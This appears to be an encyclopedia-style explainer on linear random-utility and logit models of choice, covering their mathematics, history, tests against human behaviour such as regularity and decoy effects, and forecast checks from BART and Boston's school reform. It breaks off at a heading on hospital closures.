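# Linear random-utility models of choice and how well they match human behaviour

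## What a linear random-utility model is

A linear random-utility model is a statistical model of how people choose one option from several, such as a way to get to work, a brand of coffee, a school or a hospital. The model gives each option a score by multiplying its measurable features by weights and adding the results. It then adds a random term to each score, and the option with the highest total is the predicted choice. Because of the random term, the model predicts the probability that a person will choose each option or, for a crowd, the share of people who will. Transport planners use these models to forecast who will ride a new line, economists use them to estimate how shoppers respond to prices, and AI developers use closely related models to learn from people's comparisons of a system's answers. The arithmetic is easy enough to do by hand, which partly explains the models' popularity.

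### Options, attributes, weights and the random term

Take a commuter who can go to work by car, train or bus. Those are the options, and together they make up the choice set. An attribute is a measurable feature of an option, such as its travel time or its price. A weight is a number that converts one unit of an attribute into a gain or loss of utility. Utility here means nothing more than the score on which the options compete; it has no unit, and it need not track pleasure or benefit. With x for the attributes, β for the weights and ε for the random term, the utility of an option is

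U = βx + ε

With several attributes, βx is shorthand for β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with one product per attribute. This measured part is called the linear utility and is usually written V.

The random term covers anything that affects the commuter's choice but is missing from the researcher's data, such as a bad knee, a free parking space or a dislike of the 7:40 train. The model requires that the distribution of the car's utility not depend on the other options, so a new bus line can draw the commuter away from the car but cannot make the car itself more or less attractive. Without this restriction, the model would fit almost any pattern of choices and could hardly be tested.

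Since the commuter takes the option with the highest total, only differences in utility matter. Adding ten to all three scores leaves the ranking unchanged. Facts about the commuter, such as income, are the same for every option, so they cancel out unless the researcher gives them a different weight for each option, which lets a higher income favour the car over the bus.

### The logit formula

Getting from utilities to probabilities takes an assumption about how ε is distributed. The multinomial logit model, the workhorse of the field, has every random term drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a person picks option i is then

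P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V_J)]

Here Vᵢ is the linear utility of option i, J is the number of options in the choice set, and exp(V) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power V. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Michel Bierlaire, a transport researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, gives a short derivation of the logit formula in his lecture slides, *Logit with multiple alternatives*. He groups all the rivals of option 1 into a single composite option, "anything but option 1", whose utility is the highest of the rivals' utilities. The highest of several Gumbel variables with the same spread is itself a Gumbel variable, shifted by the logarithm of the sum of the rivals' exponentials. The choice among many options therefore becomes a choice between two, and the difference between two such variables follows the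 logistic curve, which gives the formula.

The Gumbel distribution also has a scale, which governs how large the random terms tend to be. Researchers cannot estimate it from choices alone, because doubling every weight and every random term leaves every choice unchanged. They therefore fix the scale at 1 and report weights relative to the noise. Large weights can mean that people care a great deal about the attributes, or that the model omits little that affects their choices. As the noise shrinks towards zero relative to V, everybody takes the option with the highest V, and as it grows, the options' shares of the choices become equal.

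### A worked example

Suppose each minute of a trip adds −0.05 to utility and each dollar adds −0.4. The car takes 30 minutes and costs $6, so its linear utility is 30 × (−0.05) + 6 × (−0.4) = −1.5 − 2.4 = −3.9. The train takes 40 minutes and costs $4, and the bus takes 50 minutes and costs $2.

| Option | Minutes | Price | V | exp(V) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | $6 | −3.9 | 0.0202 | 24% |
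| Train | 40 | $4 | −3.6 | 0.0273 | 32% |
| Bus | 50 | $2 | −3.3 | 0.0369 | 44% |

The exponentials sum to 0.0844, and each share is the option's own exponential divided by that sum.

A single weight is hard to interpret because it depends on the noise and on the units (minutes or hours, dollars or cents). The ratio of two weights is more meaningful. Here 0.05 divided by 0.4 is 0.125, so a minute is worth 12.5 cents and an hour $7.50, which economists call the value of time. The bus comes first because the car saves 20 minutes for an extra $4, or $12 an hour, which is more than these commuters will typically pay. Still, 24% of them drive, which in the model is due to ε.

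If the price of the car trip falls to $5, the car's share rises to 32%, and the train and the bus each lose about a tenth of their riders. The losses are proportional because of the constant ratio rule, the logit property that the odds between two options do not depend on the others. The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* gives the rule that a one-unit change can shift a share by at most a quarter of the weight. For a weight of 0.4, that is at most ten percentage points per dollar, and the car gained eight points here.

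Doubling both weights, to −0.1 and −0.8, changes the original shares to about 16%, 30% and 54%. The value of time is still $7.50 an hour, so these commuters trade time for money at the same rate, but their choices are less noisy.

### Linear in the weights, linear in the attributes

The word "linear" often causes confusion in this literature. Researchers who call a model linear usually mean that utility is linear in the weights, an assumption Bierlaire's slides describe as "not as restrictive as it may seem". In the trip example, utility is also linear in the raw attributes, which is a far stronger assumption. Each extra minute lowers utility by 0.05, so going from a 5-minute trip to a 10-minute one lowers it exactly as much as going from 120 minutes to 125, which hardly anyone would believe.

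A linear model can represent nonlinear effects if the data are transformed first. If minutes are replaced by their logarithm, utility is still a weight times a number, but the step from 5 to 10 minutes counts about 17 times as much as the step from 120 to 125. The model can also include squares of attributes and interactions, such as price divided by income, which makes a dollar matter less to the rich. A quality like comfort enters as a set of yes-or-no attributes, one for each level except a baseline. McFadden, the economist most responsible for the model's spread, observed in his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that a sum of suitably chosen terms can approximate any smooth utility function as closely as one likes.

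The model is no longer linear in its unknowns if the weight on price varies with income raised to a power that must also be estimated. Adding many powers of travel time keeps the model linear in its weights, but Bierlaire warns that the terms become correlated and hard to interpret, and that the model starts to fit noise in the sample.

The claims that each extra minute of travel lowers utility by the same amount, and that the value of time is $7.50 an hour for everyone on every trip, assume linearity in the raw attributes. Evidence that short and long trips differ refutes them. It doesn't affect the claim that the weights are easy to estimate, which depends on linearity in the weights. But if people like the train more or less depending on which other options are available, transforming the train's own attributes won't help, because in the model an option's utility can't depend on the other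 options.

The trip model can make a wrong prediction for three reasons. The linear formula may leave out a curved effect or an interaction. The logit form may be wrong, for instance because a commuter who dislikes crowds gives both the train and the bus lower scores, so their random terms are not independent. Or the random-utility assumption may be wrong, because no set of scores unaffected by the other available options could produce the choices people make. Some of these problems are much harder to fix than others, and much of the disagreement about these models comes from mistaking evidence against one assumption for evidence against another.

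### Where the model came from

The random term began in psychology, in studies of how people compare weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. An observer shown the same pair twice does not always give the same answer. From this, the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone concluded in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value. He defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. How often people judge A better than B then gives the distance between A and B on the scale.

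In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, also a psychologist, started from an axiom, the constant ratio rule, rather than from an assumption about fluctuating impressions. He deduced that each option has a positive number, and that the probability of choosing it is that number divided by the sum of the numbers for all the options. Writing each number as exp(V) gives the logit formula.

Economists had considered probabilistic choice before Luce. According to *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant 2018), Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen used the probability that a consumer ranks one thing above another as early as 1936, but almost nobody took up the idea. Jacob Marschak returned to it in the 1950s under the influence of experimental psychology, and in 1960 he and H. D. Block proved that every model of Luce's type can be derived from some random-utility model. Daniel McFadden later showed that if the random terms behind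 such a model are independent and identically distributed, they must follow a Gumbel distribution, which he called Weibull.

Modern work usually starts from McFadden's 1974 paper on "conditional logit", though the formula was already in use. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, says the novelty was deriving the formula from an economic theory of how a population chooses. It also describes a change in what the randomness means. The psychologists treated an individual's choice as random, whereas McFadden assumed that each person has definite preferences and that the randomness comes from which person the researcher happens to draw and what the researcher fails to measure. In the trip example, a 44% share for the bus could mean that every commuter takes it on 44% of mornings,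 or that 44% of commuters take it every morning. One observation per person cannot distinguish the two, and the difference may not matter to a bus company planning its fleet. McFadden allowed in 1976 that random preferences within each person might be the sounder account of behaviour.

### Estimating the weights

Researchers estimate the weights from records of what people chose and the attributes of the options they turned down. One traveller in a 1989 data set on trips between Toronto and Montreal flew, at a cost of about $143; the record also lists the train at $58, the bus at $28 and the drive at $72, with the minutes for each. Given any trial set of weights, the logit formula assigns a probability to every recorded choice. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the whole record most probable, usually by maximising the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. As Bierlaire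 explains in *Maximum likelihood estimation*, when the logit is linear in the weights, this sum has no local maximum below the highest one, so a computer that keeps increasing it reaches the best answer. At the maximum, the average of each attribute over the chosen options is the same in the data as under the model. Commuters whose choices yielded the trip weights above, for example, would have average trips of 42 minutes and $3.61. The attributes also have to vary separately, and in the trip example they do not, because each step from car to train to bus adds ten minutes and takes off two dollars. Weights of −0.01 per minute and −0.2 per dollar would give exactly the same three shares but a value of time of only $3 an hour. Even data from a million commuters facing that one choice set would not show which weights are right, so researchers need trips on which time and price vary differently.

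### Three senses of reproducing behaviour

Some evidence for these models comes from how well they fit past choices. McFadden's index of fit is 1 − L/L₀, where L is the model's maximised log-likelihood and L₀ is that of a model with only a constant for each option. An index of zero means that including attributes such as time and price did not improve the fit. Any logit with a constant for each option automatically matches the overall shares in the sample, so matching them is not evidence for the model.

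Forecasting new choices is harder because the weights have to hold for other people, other prices or an option that did not exist when the data were collected. McFadden's group, for example, forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. A new option has no past choices from which to estimate its constant, so the forecaster has to guess the constant or leave it out.

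The remaining sense concerns patterns that choices must follow if the model is true, whatever the weights. One is regularity, which means that under any random-utility model, adding an option never raises the chance that someone picks an existing one. Another involves only choices between pairs. Suppose 70% of commuters pick the car over the train, 70% the train over the bus, and 70% the bus over the car. Anyone who ranks the three options can hold at most two of these preferences, so under a random-utility model the three percentages can add up to at most 200. These add up to 210, so no random-utility model can produce them, whatever its weights, attributes or distribution for ε.

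## What the mathematics allows and rules out

The logit formula reproduces several familiar features of human choice. Improving an option's attributes raises its share, and people trade one attribute against another, as the commuters in the trip example did with minutes and dollars. People also choose less consistently when the options are close in utility. If only the train and the bus are available, their linear utilities differ by 0.3, and 57% of commuters take the bus. If the random term takes a fresh value each morning, a commuter makes the same choice on two mornings only 51% of the time. If a taxi that takes 30 minutes and costs $20 replaces the train, the gap grows to 6.2, only 0.2% of commuters take the taxi, and a commuter makes the same choice on two mornings 99.6% of the time.

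These tendencies in data are only weak evidence for the logit in particular, because the probit, a random-utility model with normally distributed random terms, produces all of them too.

### The constant ratio rule

The logit's most distinctive prediction concerns the odds between two options. Every share has the same denominator, so it cancels when one share is divided by another:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(Vᵢ) / exp(Vⱼ) = exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

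The ratio of two options' shares does not depend on any third option. In the trip example, the car's share is 74% of the train's whether or not there is a bus. If the bus line closes, the model predicts that 43% of travelers will drive and 57% will take the train, with former bus riders splitting between the two in the same proportion as everyone else. But many of them presumably rode the bus because they have no car.

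The rule is convenient when it holds. A planner can estimate weights from choices among a few of the options and apply them to the full set, or add a new option by adding one more exponential to the sum. But the rule gives badly wrong predictions when two options are near-copies. Bierlaire computes the standard example in *Nested logit models*. A car and a bus take equally long and nothing else enters the utility, so each gets half the trips. If some of the buses are red and the rest blue, and the two colours are listed as separate options, all three linear utilities are equal and the logit gives each option one third. The difference in paint has cut the predicted share of car trips from a half to a third. Nearly everyone would expect the drivers to keep driving and the bus riders to split between the colours, for shares of 50%, 25% and 25%.

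The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book, using recordings of music instead of buses. He argued that a second recording of the same Beethoven symphony should take buyers mainly from the other Beethoven recording and hardly any from Debussy. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, traces the bus example, the best-known one against the logit, to a 1974 paper by McFadden, the logit's chief advocate.

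The trouble also appears when there are only two options at a time, as in an example by the statistician L. J. Savage. A child is equally likely to choose a pony or a bicycle, but when offered the same bicycle with or without a speedometer, the child chooses the one with the speedometer, say, 99 times in 100. In a logit, the speedometer must then be worth 4.6 units of utility (the logarithm of 99). Since the pony and the plain bicycle have equal utility, the child must also choose the bicycle with the speedometer over the pony 99 times in 100, even though a speedometer should have little effect on that choice.

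Changing the distribution of the random terms doesn't solve the red bus/blue bus problem. The problem arises in any model that gives each option one fixed score and in which an option's share rises with its own score and falls with its rivals' scores. Every model with independent, identically distributed random terms works this way. The cause is the assumption that the random terms are independent, when in fact whatever makes a person like the red bus this morning, such as a stop near the door, makes the blue bus attractive as well.

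### Regularity

Random utility in general is much looser than the logit, but it does rule some things out. The proof of regularity, the rule that a new option never raises an old one's share, takes two lines. The economist Natenzon (2016) gives the argument for three options:

P(A from A, B, C) = Pr(U_A > U_B and U_A > U_C)

≤ Pr(U_A > U_B) = P(A from A, B)

Whenever A beats both B and a third option, it also beats B, so adding the third option can't raise the probability of choosing A. The proof requires only that U_A and U_B have the same joint distribution with and without the third option. It doesn't require a linear formula or a Gumbel distribution, and the random terms may be correlated in any way.

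Regularity alone rules out the circle of 70% preferences among car, train and bus. Each option gets 30% against one of its rivals, so none could exceed 30% when all three are on offer, and the three shares would add up to at most 90%.

If every individual in a crowd satisfies regularity, the crowd does too, because averaging their choice probabilities preserves it. So if a crowd violates regularity, and the people who saw the smaller choice set were like those who saw the larger one, at least some individuals violate it.

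### The Block–Marschak inequalities

Regularity is a consequence of random utility, and choices can satisfy it and still be incompatible with every random-utility model. The complete test is a list of inequalities that Block and Marschak derived in 1960. For any option x and any choice set S that contains it,

Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · P(x from T) ≥ 0

The sum runs over every set T that contains S, including S itself, and |T| is the number of options in T. The sign flips with each option added. Under random utility, the sum is the probability that x has higher utility than every other option in S and lower utility than every option outside S, so it can't be negative.

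The sums are easy to interpret with three options, A, B and C. Someone who takes B from the pair {B, C} but not from all three must rank A first, B second and C last. B's share against C minus its three-way share is therefore the fraction of people with that ranking. Davis-Stober and colleagues give an example in which, in pairs, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 80%. When all three are on offer, A gets 60%, B 10% and C 30%. The table shows the computed share of people holding each ranking, first for these probabilities and then with the three-way shares changed to 60%, 20% and 20%.

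| Ranking, best first | How to compute it | Shares 60/10/30 | Shares 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B against C, minus B's three-way share | 50% | 40% |
| A, C, B | C against B, minus C's three-way share | 10% | 20% |
| B, A, C | A against C, minus A's three-way share | 20% | 20% |
| B, C, A | C against A, minus C's three-way share | −10% | 0% |
| C, A, B | A against B, minus A's three-way share | 10% | 10% |
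| C, B, A | B against A, minus B's three-way share | 20% | 10% |

The original numbers would require minus 10% of the crowd to rank B first, C second and A last, because C gets 20% of choices against A alone but 30% when B is added. With the altered numbers, no ranking has a negative share, and a crowd with those rankings would produce exactly the stated choices. No logit model could produce them, because a logit keeps the ratio of A's share to B's fixed, and here it is 7 to 3 when only A and B are offered and 3 to 1 when C is present.

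With three options, regularity is the whole test. With four, the inequalities are stricter. One of them, for options a, b, c and d, can be rearranged to

P(a from a, b) − P(a from a, b, d) ≥ P(a from a, b, c) − P(a from a, b, c, d)

Adding option d must take at least as many choices from option a when option c is absent as when c is present, because anyone who would switch from a to d with c available would also switch without it.

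Block and Marschak proved that random utility implies a set of inequalities on choice probabilities. In 1978, the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if all the inequalities hold, some distribution of rankings reproduces every choice probability. Checking them is therefore a complete test of random utility, but with five options it requires choice data from all 26 sets of two or more.

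### Nested and mixed logit

Since the red and blue buses fail because the logit's random terms are independent, the natural repair is to let them be correlated. In a nested logit the researcher sorts the options into groups, called nests, and the options in a nest share part of their random utility. If the two buses form a nest, their joint appeal is

μ · ln[exp(V_red/μ) + exp(V_blue/μ)]

where μ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much independent variation remains inside the nest. The car competes with that number, and the riders who choose the nest then divide between the colours by an ordinary logit. With μ = 1 the thirds return. With μ = 0.5 the car gets 41% and each bus 29%, and as μ approaches zero the shares approach 50%, 25% and 25%. The constant ratio rule still holds within each nest, and the researcher has to decide on the nests beforehand, which is awkward for something like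 a shared taxi that resembles both a car and a bus.

Mixed logit gets its correlation from differences between people. Each person's choices follow a logit, but the weights vary across the population according to a distribution f, and the predicted share is the average of all those logits:

P(i) = ∫ [exp(βxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ)] f(β) dβ

Suppose half the commuters like buses and put a weight of +3 on an option being a bus, while the other half dislike them and put a weight of −3 on it. The crowd splits evenly between a car and one bus. If a second bus of another colour is added, the car keeps 47% and each bus gets 27%. Each commuter obeys the constant ratio rule even though the crowd's shares violate it, so a violation in market shares reveals little about any one person.

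The integral has no closed-form solution, so researchers approximate it by drawing many sets of weights at random and averaging the logit shares. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) credit Boyd and Mellman and, independently, Cardell and Dunbar with introducing the model in 1980.

### How much mixed logit can represent

McFadden and Train proved a theorem that people often quote as "mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model". Under the theorem's conditions, for any margin of error there is a mixed logit whose choice probabilities stay within that margin of the true ones for every person and every choice set. Utility in the true model may be any bounded, continuous function of an option's measured attributes, its unmeasured ones and the person's tastes. The measured attributes and personal characteristics must lie within bounded ranges, the number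 of options must have an upper limit, all options must be distinct, and ties must have probability zero. Tastes may differ in any way between people but can't depend on which options those people face.

To prove the theorem, McFadden and Train approximate the true utility by a polynomial in the attributes, with random coefficients, and then add Gumbel noise too small to change many choices. The result is a mixed logit, but its "attributes" are powers and products of the raw ones, up to whatever order the desired accuracy requires, and its weights may follow any distribution. McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem gives no practical guidance on how many terms are needed or which family of distributions will suffice, and that estimation can break down. They are somewhat reassured by simulations in which fairly simple distributions captured complicated differences in taste.

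Much applied work puts the raw attributes into the formula and gives the weights a normal distribution. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) states the exact condition under which a model with a given list of attributes can approximate every random-utility model on a fixed set of options, across choice sets of different sizes. The condition is that no option's list of attributes is a combination of the others' with coefficients that sum to one, even if some are negative. Barring coincidences, this holds exactly when the number of attributes is at least the number of options minus one.

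With two attributes and three options, the trip example passes the count, but it fails the condition because the train, at 40 minutes and $4, happens to lie exactly halfway between the car and the bus. Whatever a commuter's weights, the train's linear utility is the average of the other two, so it can never be the highest or the lowest. Adding a constant to the train's utility helps only if everybody agrees about trains. If half the commuters rank the train first, then the car, then the bus, and the other half have the reverse order, the first half need a positive constant and the second half a negative one. No distribution of weights on minutes and dollars can then produce both rankings with a single constant.

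How much this matters in practice depends on the rankings people hold. The 2026 paper examines DVD sales data with four options and two attributes, one fewer than the linear model needs to produce every ranking. The linear mixed logit can't produce half of the 24 possible rankings, and it can't produce much switching between products 1 and 3 or between products 2 and 4. The paper then imagines a shop that must drop product 1 or product 2. A quarter of the customers want product 1 but would switch to product 3, which earns the shop the most. Another quarter want product 2 and would leave without it. A manager who relies on the linear model would miss the switch from 1 to 3, may drop product 2, and would then lose the customers who wanted it.

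Adding the squares of two attributes and their product gives five terms, enough in general to fit any utilities for six options. Grocery shelves and hospital lists have far more options, and each extra term raises the risk of fitting noise. A good match to one set of market shares is not evidence that the model is right, because the option-specific constants alone guarantee it, and the errors appear only when an option is added or removed.

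### Similarity, compromise and attraction

In the three best-known context effects, the other options on offer shift people's preferences. Writers often cite all three together as evidence against random utility. Davis-Stober and colleagues went back to the original definitions and found that the literature uses each name for several different things, with different consequences for random utility.

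In Amos Tversky's 1972 definition, the similarity effect occurs when a new option takes proportionally more from the option it resembles than from one it doesn't. In the bus example, the effect appears if a crowd is split into four equal groups with the rankings red–blue–car, blue–red–car, car–red–blue and car–blue–red. The crowd divides evenly between any two options, but when all three are available, 50% choose the car and 25% choose each bus. The effect contradicts the constant ratio rule but is compatible with random utility.

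The compromise effect is the gain an option makes when it becomes the middle one in the set, as the train does when the car is added to the train and the bus. In Itamar Simonson's 1989 version, the middle option's own share rises, which violates regularity and is therefore inconsistent with random utility. In Tversky and Simonson's 1993 version, the middle option gains only relative to its neighbour, which random utility allows. For example, suppose half of all commuters rank the train first and half rank it last, and each half is evenly split between preferring the car and preferring the bus. The train then gets half the choices when paired with either the car or the bus, but twice the car's share when all three are on offer.

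That population is odd, though, because a quarter of its members like the car best and the train least, although the train is nearer to the car in both time and price. Tversky and Simonson proved that random utility can't generate even the relative gain if people who rank one extreme first are at least as likely as everyone else to prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme. So the 1993 effect is evidence against random utility combined with this plausible restriction on tastes, and random utility can still be defended by giving up the restriction.

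The attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described in 1982, is a gain in an option's share when a similar but clearly worse option, a decoy, is added. For example, a stopping train that takes 45 minutes and costs $4.50 is slower and more expensive than the ordinary train, but still faster than the bus. If adding it raises the ordinary train's share above what the train got against the bus alone, the choices violate both regularity and the constant ratio rule. Nested and mixed logit can't account for this, because they are random-utility models and so must satisfy regularity.

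Many later experiments compare two choice sets, each containing the same two targets and a decoy aimed at one of them, and never offer the two targets alone. Random utility can account for some of the results. If 5% of people prefer each decoy to everything else, and the remaining rankings are arranged suitably, the first target gets 50% beside its own decoy and 45% beside its rival's, and the rival gains the same amount when the decoys are swapped. But regularity implies that swapping the decoys can't move a target's share by more than the share of people who choose the rival's decoy. If only 2% pick that decoy, a ten-point swing is inconsistent with random utility.

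### Utilities that depend on the choice set

The proof of regularity fails if the utilities themselves change when an option is added. Regenwetter therefore argues in *Random utility without regularity* that researchers have rejected more than the evidence against regularity justifies. He allows people to have different random utilities in different contexts and still choose the option with the highest utility each time.

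Regenwetter's *Random Utility without Regularity* slides (2018) use the example of a shopper choosing between a television with a better picture (the target) and a more reliable one (the competitor). The shopper's utilities are one set of random variables when choosing between these two, and another set when a decoy is added. Choosing the target from the pair and choosing it from the three therefore depend on different variables, so neither event contains the other and the two-line proof of regularity no longer applies. Regenwetter then assumes that the shopper always prefers the target to the decoy, and that anyone who prefers the target in the pair still prefers it to the competitor when the decoy is present. Under these restrictions, adding the decoy can only raise the target's share or leave it unchanged, whereas regularity rules out a rise.

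*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* proves that a plain logit whose constants are free to change with every choice set can approximate any pattern of choice, so it makes no predictions unless that dependence is restricted. Researchers restrict it in different ways. Manzini and Mariotti (2016), in *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*, allow a person's utility only two forms, with probabilities that vary with the choice set, and show that this is enough to produce the attraction effect. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) extends the Block–Marschak inequalities to utilities that depend on how the options are framed.

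Most economists include the fixed distribution of utilities in the definition of a random-utility model, so they would say the attraction effect refutes random utility. Regenwetter would say it refutes only the fixed distribution. The disagreement is partly over a name, but it affects what one may infer. A decoy that works shows that values shift with the choice set, but people might still be choosing the option they value most at that moment. Forecasting depends on the fixed distribution, because a planner who wants to predict the effect of a new train line needs utilities that don't change when the line opens.

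### What linearity in the raw attributes adds

Multiplying raw minutes and dollars by fixed weights adds assumptions that are separate from those about the random terms. One is that the value of time is the same on every trip. Another is that losses and equal gains count the same, so if a one-dollar fare rise lowers the bus's V by 0.4, a one-dollar cut raises it by 0.4. Shoppers may instead judge prices against what they usually pay, which is called reference dependence. Separate weights for dollars above and below the usual price would represent this and keep the formula linear in its weights. But if shoppers judge a price against the other options on the shelf, the utility of one option depends on its rivals, and the model may no longer be a random-utility model.

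Linearity also means that more of an attribute is always better or always worse, so the model cannot represent someone who prefers medium sweetness. Nor can it treat any attribute as essential. If stairs at the station carry a weight of −5, a fare cut of $12.50 makes up for them exactly, even for a commuter in a wheelchair. Mixed logit softens this restriction by giving some people very large weights. Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model removes the trade-off. A person picks a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, discards every option without it, and repeats until one option is left. Tversky proved that this procedure satisfies random utility even though it doesn't add up scores. Evidence that people refuse to trade off some attribute therefore counts against the linear formula but not against random utility.

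| Pattern in people's choices | Assumption it breaks | What can still represent it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra minute matters less on a long trip | Linearity in the raw attributes | Transformed attributes, such as the logarithm of minutes |
| Paying more than usual hurts more than paying less pleases | Linearity in the raw attributes | Separate weights for losses and gains |
| A moderate level of an attribute is best | Linearity in the raw attributes | A squared term |
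| No discount makes up for a missing feature | Linearity in the raw attributes | Elimination by aspects |
| A new option takes share mostly from those it resembles (similarity effect) | Logit form | Nested or mixed logit |
| The middle option gains relative to its neighbour (compromise effect, 1993) | Logit form | Random utility, if some people rank the middle option last |
| The middle option's own share rises (compromise effect, 1989) | Random utility | Utilities that depend on the choice set |
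| A decoy raises its target's share above the two-option level (attraction effect) | Random utility | Utilities that depend on the choice set |
| Swapping decoys moves a target's share by more than the share choosing the rival's decoy | Random utility | Utilities that depend on the choice set |
| Three pairwise preferences run in a circle and add up to more than 200% | Random utility | Utilities that depend on the choice set |

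## Forecasts checked against what people then did

The surest test of a choice model is to publish a forecast before people's options change, then compare it with what they choose afterwards. Few researchers have done this, because it requires gathering data before the change and recording what comparable people did after it. Natural disasters allow a substitute test. When one closes a hospital overnight, researchers can estimate a model on records from before the closure and compare its predictions with records from after it.

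### A new railway in the San Francisco Bay Area

Around 1970, transport planners relied mainly on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and predict more traffic between two zones the larger they are and the shorter the trip. These models are of little use for forecasting ridership on a railway that hasn't opened. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) describes how he chose BART, the San Francisco Bay Area rail system then under construction, as a hard test of his alternative, a logit model of individual travellers' choices. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and a larger sample in 1973, then forecast how people would get to work once the trains were running. In 1975, with BART in service, they interviewed the same people again.

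The official forecast had BART carrying about 15% of work trips. The logit put it at 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast before BART | Actual, 1975 | Forecast minus actual, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |

The model is best known for its BART forecast in the last row, but the other rows are a better guide to its accuracy. Overall, the forecast put about four in every hundred commuters in the wrong row. Its errors in the other rows were one to four points, so missing by only a tenth of a point on BART took some luck. The official forecast was also a weak benchmark, since McFadden describes it as a loose gravity calculation with some boosterism mixed in.

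McFadden writes that his team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". The weight on walking in their linear utility was wrong, so they overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and underrated the importance of reaching a BART station by car or bus. The model predicted ridership well, but a planner who used it to decide how much parking the stations needed would probably have built too little.

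The team also overestimated bus use once BART was running. Under the constant ratio rule, the logit predicts that a new railway takes riders from cars and buses in proportion to their shares, so it would overestimate bus use if BART drew mainly on bus riders. The shares alone don't show whether that was the cause.

### Boston's new school plan

Decades later, Pathak and Shi (2018, *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work*) published a choice model's forecasts before a school choice reform and then checked them. They believe theirs is the first study to do this since BART.

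Until 2013 Boston had three large school zones, and parents ranked the elementary schools in their own zone along with a few outside it. No family could gain by misstating its ranking under the city's assignment procedure, so Pathak and Shi could treat the rankings as real preferences. In 2014 the city replaced the zones with a list for each home address, which consisted of every school within a mile and the nearest schools in the better tiers. The city based the tiers on test scores. The average applicant for K1, the optional kindergarten year, kept nine schools, lost sixteen and gained about three.

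Pathak and Shi compared three ways of predicting the new rankings. Their logit has a constant for each school and weights on walking distance, on whether the child or a sibling already goes there, on programmes for children learning English, and on combinations of family and school characteristics. Their mixed logit lets several of those weights vary from family to family. The third method is a rule of thumb with nothing to estimate, which assumes that every family puts the child's current programme first, then a sibling's school, then a suitable language programme, then the school in the better tier, and breaks remaining ties by distance. City staff had used similar reasoning in their own analysis.

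The researchers posted their forecasts before families submitted any choices under the new plan. The mixed logit took too long to estimate, so for that model they fixed only the list of variables in advance.

For each of Boston's 14 neighbourhoods, Pathak and Shi forecast outcomes that the city was arguing about. These included "access to quality", a child's chance of a place at a top-tier school if the family ranks all such schools first, and the number of children left without a place. The table shows the combined error across the neighbourhoods (the square root of the summed squared errors), first with the applicants Pathak and Shi had predicted and then with those who really applied. K2 is the compulsory kindergarten year. A combined error of 13 points corresponds to about 3.5 points in a typical neighbourhood.

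| Outcome | Grade | Applicants | Rule of thumb | Logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to quality (points) | K1 | Predicted | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| | K1 | Actual | 22 | 5 | 6 |
| | K2 | Predicted | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| | K2 | Actual | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| Children without a place | K1 | Predicted | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| | K1 | Actual | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| | K2 | Predicted | 34 | 41 | 40 |
| | K2 | Actual | 15 | 14 | 15 |

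After a trial run on the previous year's data, Pathak and Shi expected the logit models to forecast best throughout. The models did so in K1, but in K2 a simple rule was slightly more accurate on both outcomes.

The main source of error was the forecast of who would apply, which comes from demographic trends, not from the choice model. Pathak and Shi predicted that 1,482 children would move up from K1 to K2, and 2,051 did. They predicted 2,196 newcomers to K2, and 1,875 came. They expected 31% of K2 applicants to qualify for English-learner programmes, but only 15% did after a different office changed the qualifying test. With the actual applicants, the logit's error on children without a place in K2 fell from 41 to 14. The rule of thumb's error on access to quality in K2 rose from 13 points to 22, because its mistakes about choices had been offsetting the mistakes about applicants.

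Pathak and Shi then re-estimated the models on the choices families made under the new plan. The new weights predicted hardly better than the old ones, though they should have predicted much better if the reform had changed what families wanted. With the actual applicants, switching from the old weights to the new raised the logit's error on access to quality from 5 points to 7 in K1 and from 12 to 13 in K2. Its prediction of a K1 family's first choice was wrong 54% of the time with the old weights and 49% with the new.

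This is good evidence that the weights carried over to new lists of schools. However, the reform was a milder test than it might seem from the loss of sixteen schools, because the city mostly removed schools that families weren't ranking first. Among K1 applicants under the old plan, 84% had a first choice that the new plan would still have offered them. Under the new plan, 93% chose a first school that the old plan would also have allowed.

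The errors still mattered for policy. Boston had considered eight plans, and Pathak and Shi measured how often a forecast would put two of them in the wrong order. They took as correct the order given by a logit estimated on the new choices and applied to the new applicants. A logit with the old weights reversed 5% of the comparisons when applied to the new applicants and 16% when applied to the old ones, while the rule of thumb reversed 32%. Pathak and Shi conclude that the city might have picked a different plan if it had known who would apply. Their benchmark is itself a logit, since nobody can observe the outcomes of the plans Boston turned down, and this favours the other logits in the comparison.

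Mixed logit did no better than plain logit in any of these comparisons. Pathak and Shi suggest that their data were rich enough to make random weights unnecessary, because they knew the walking distance from every child's home to every school.

### Hospitals that closed overnight

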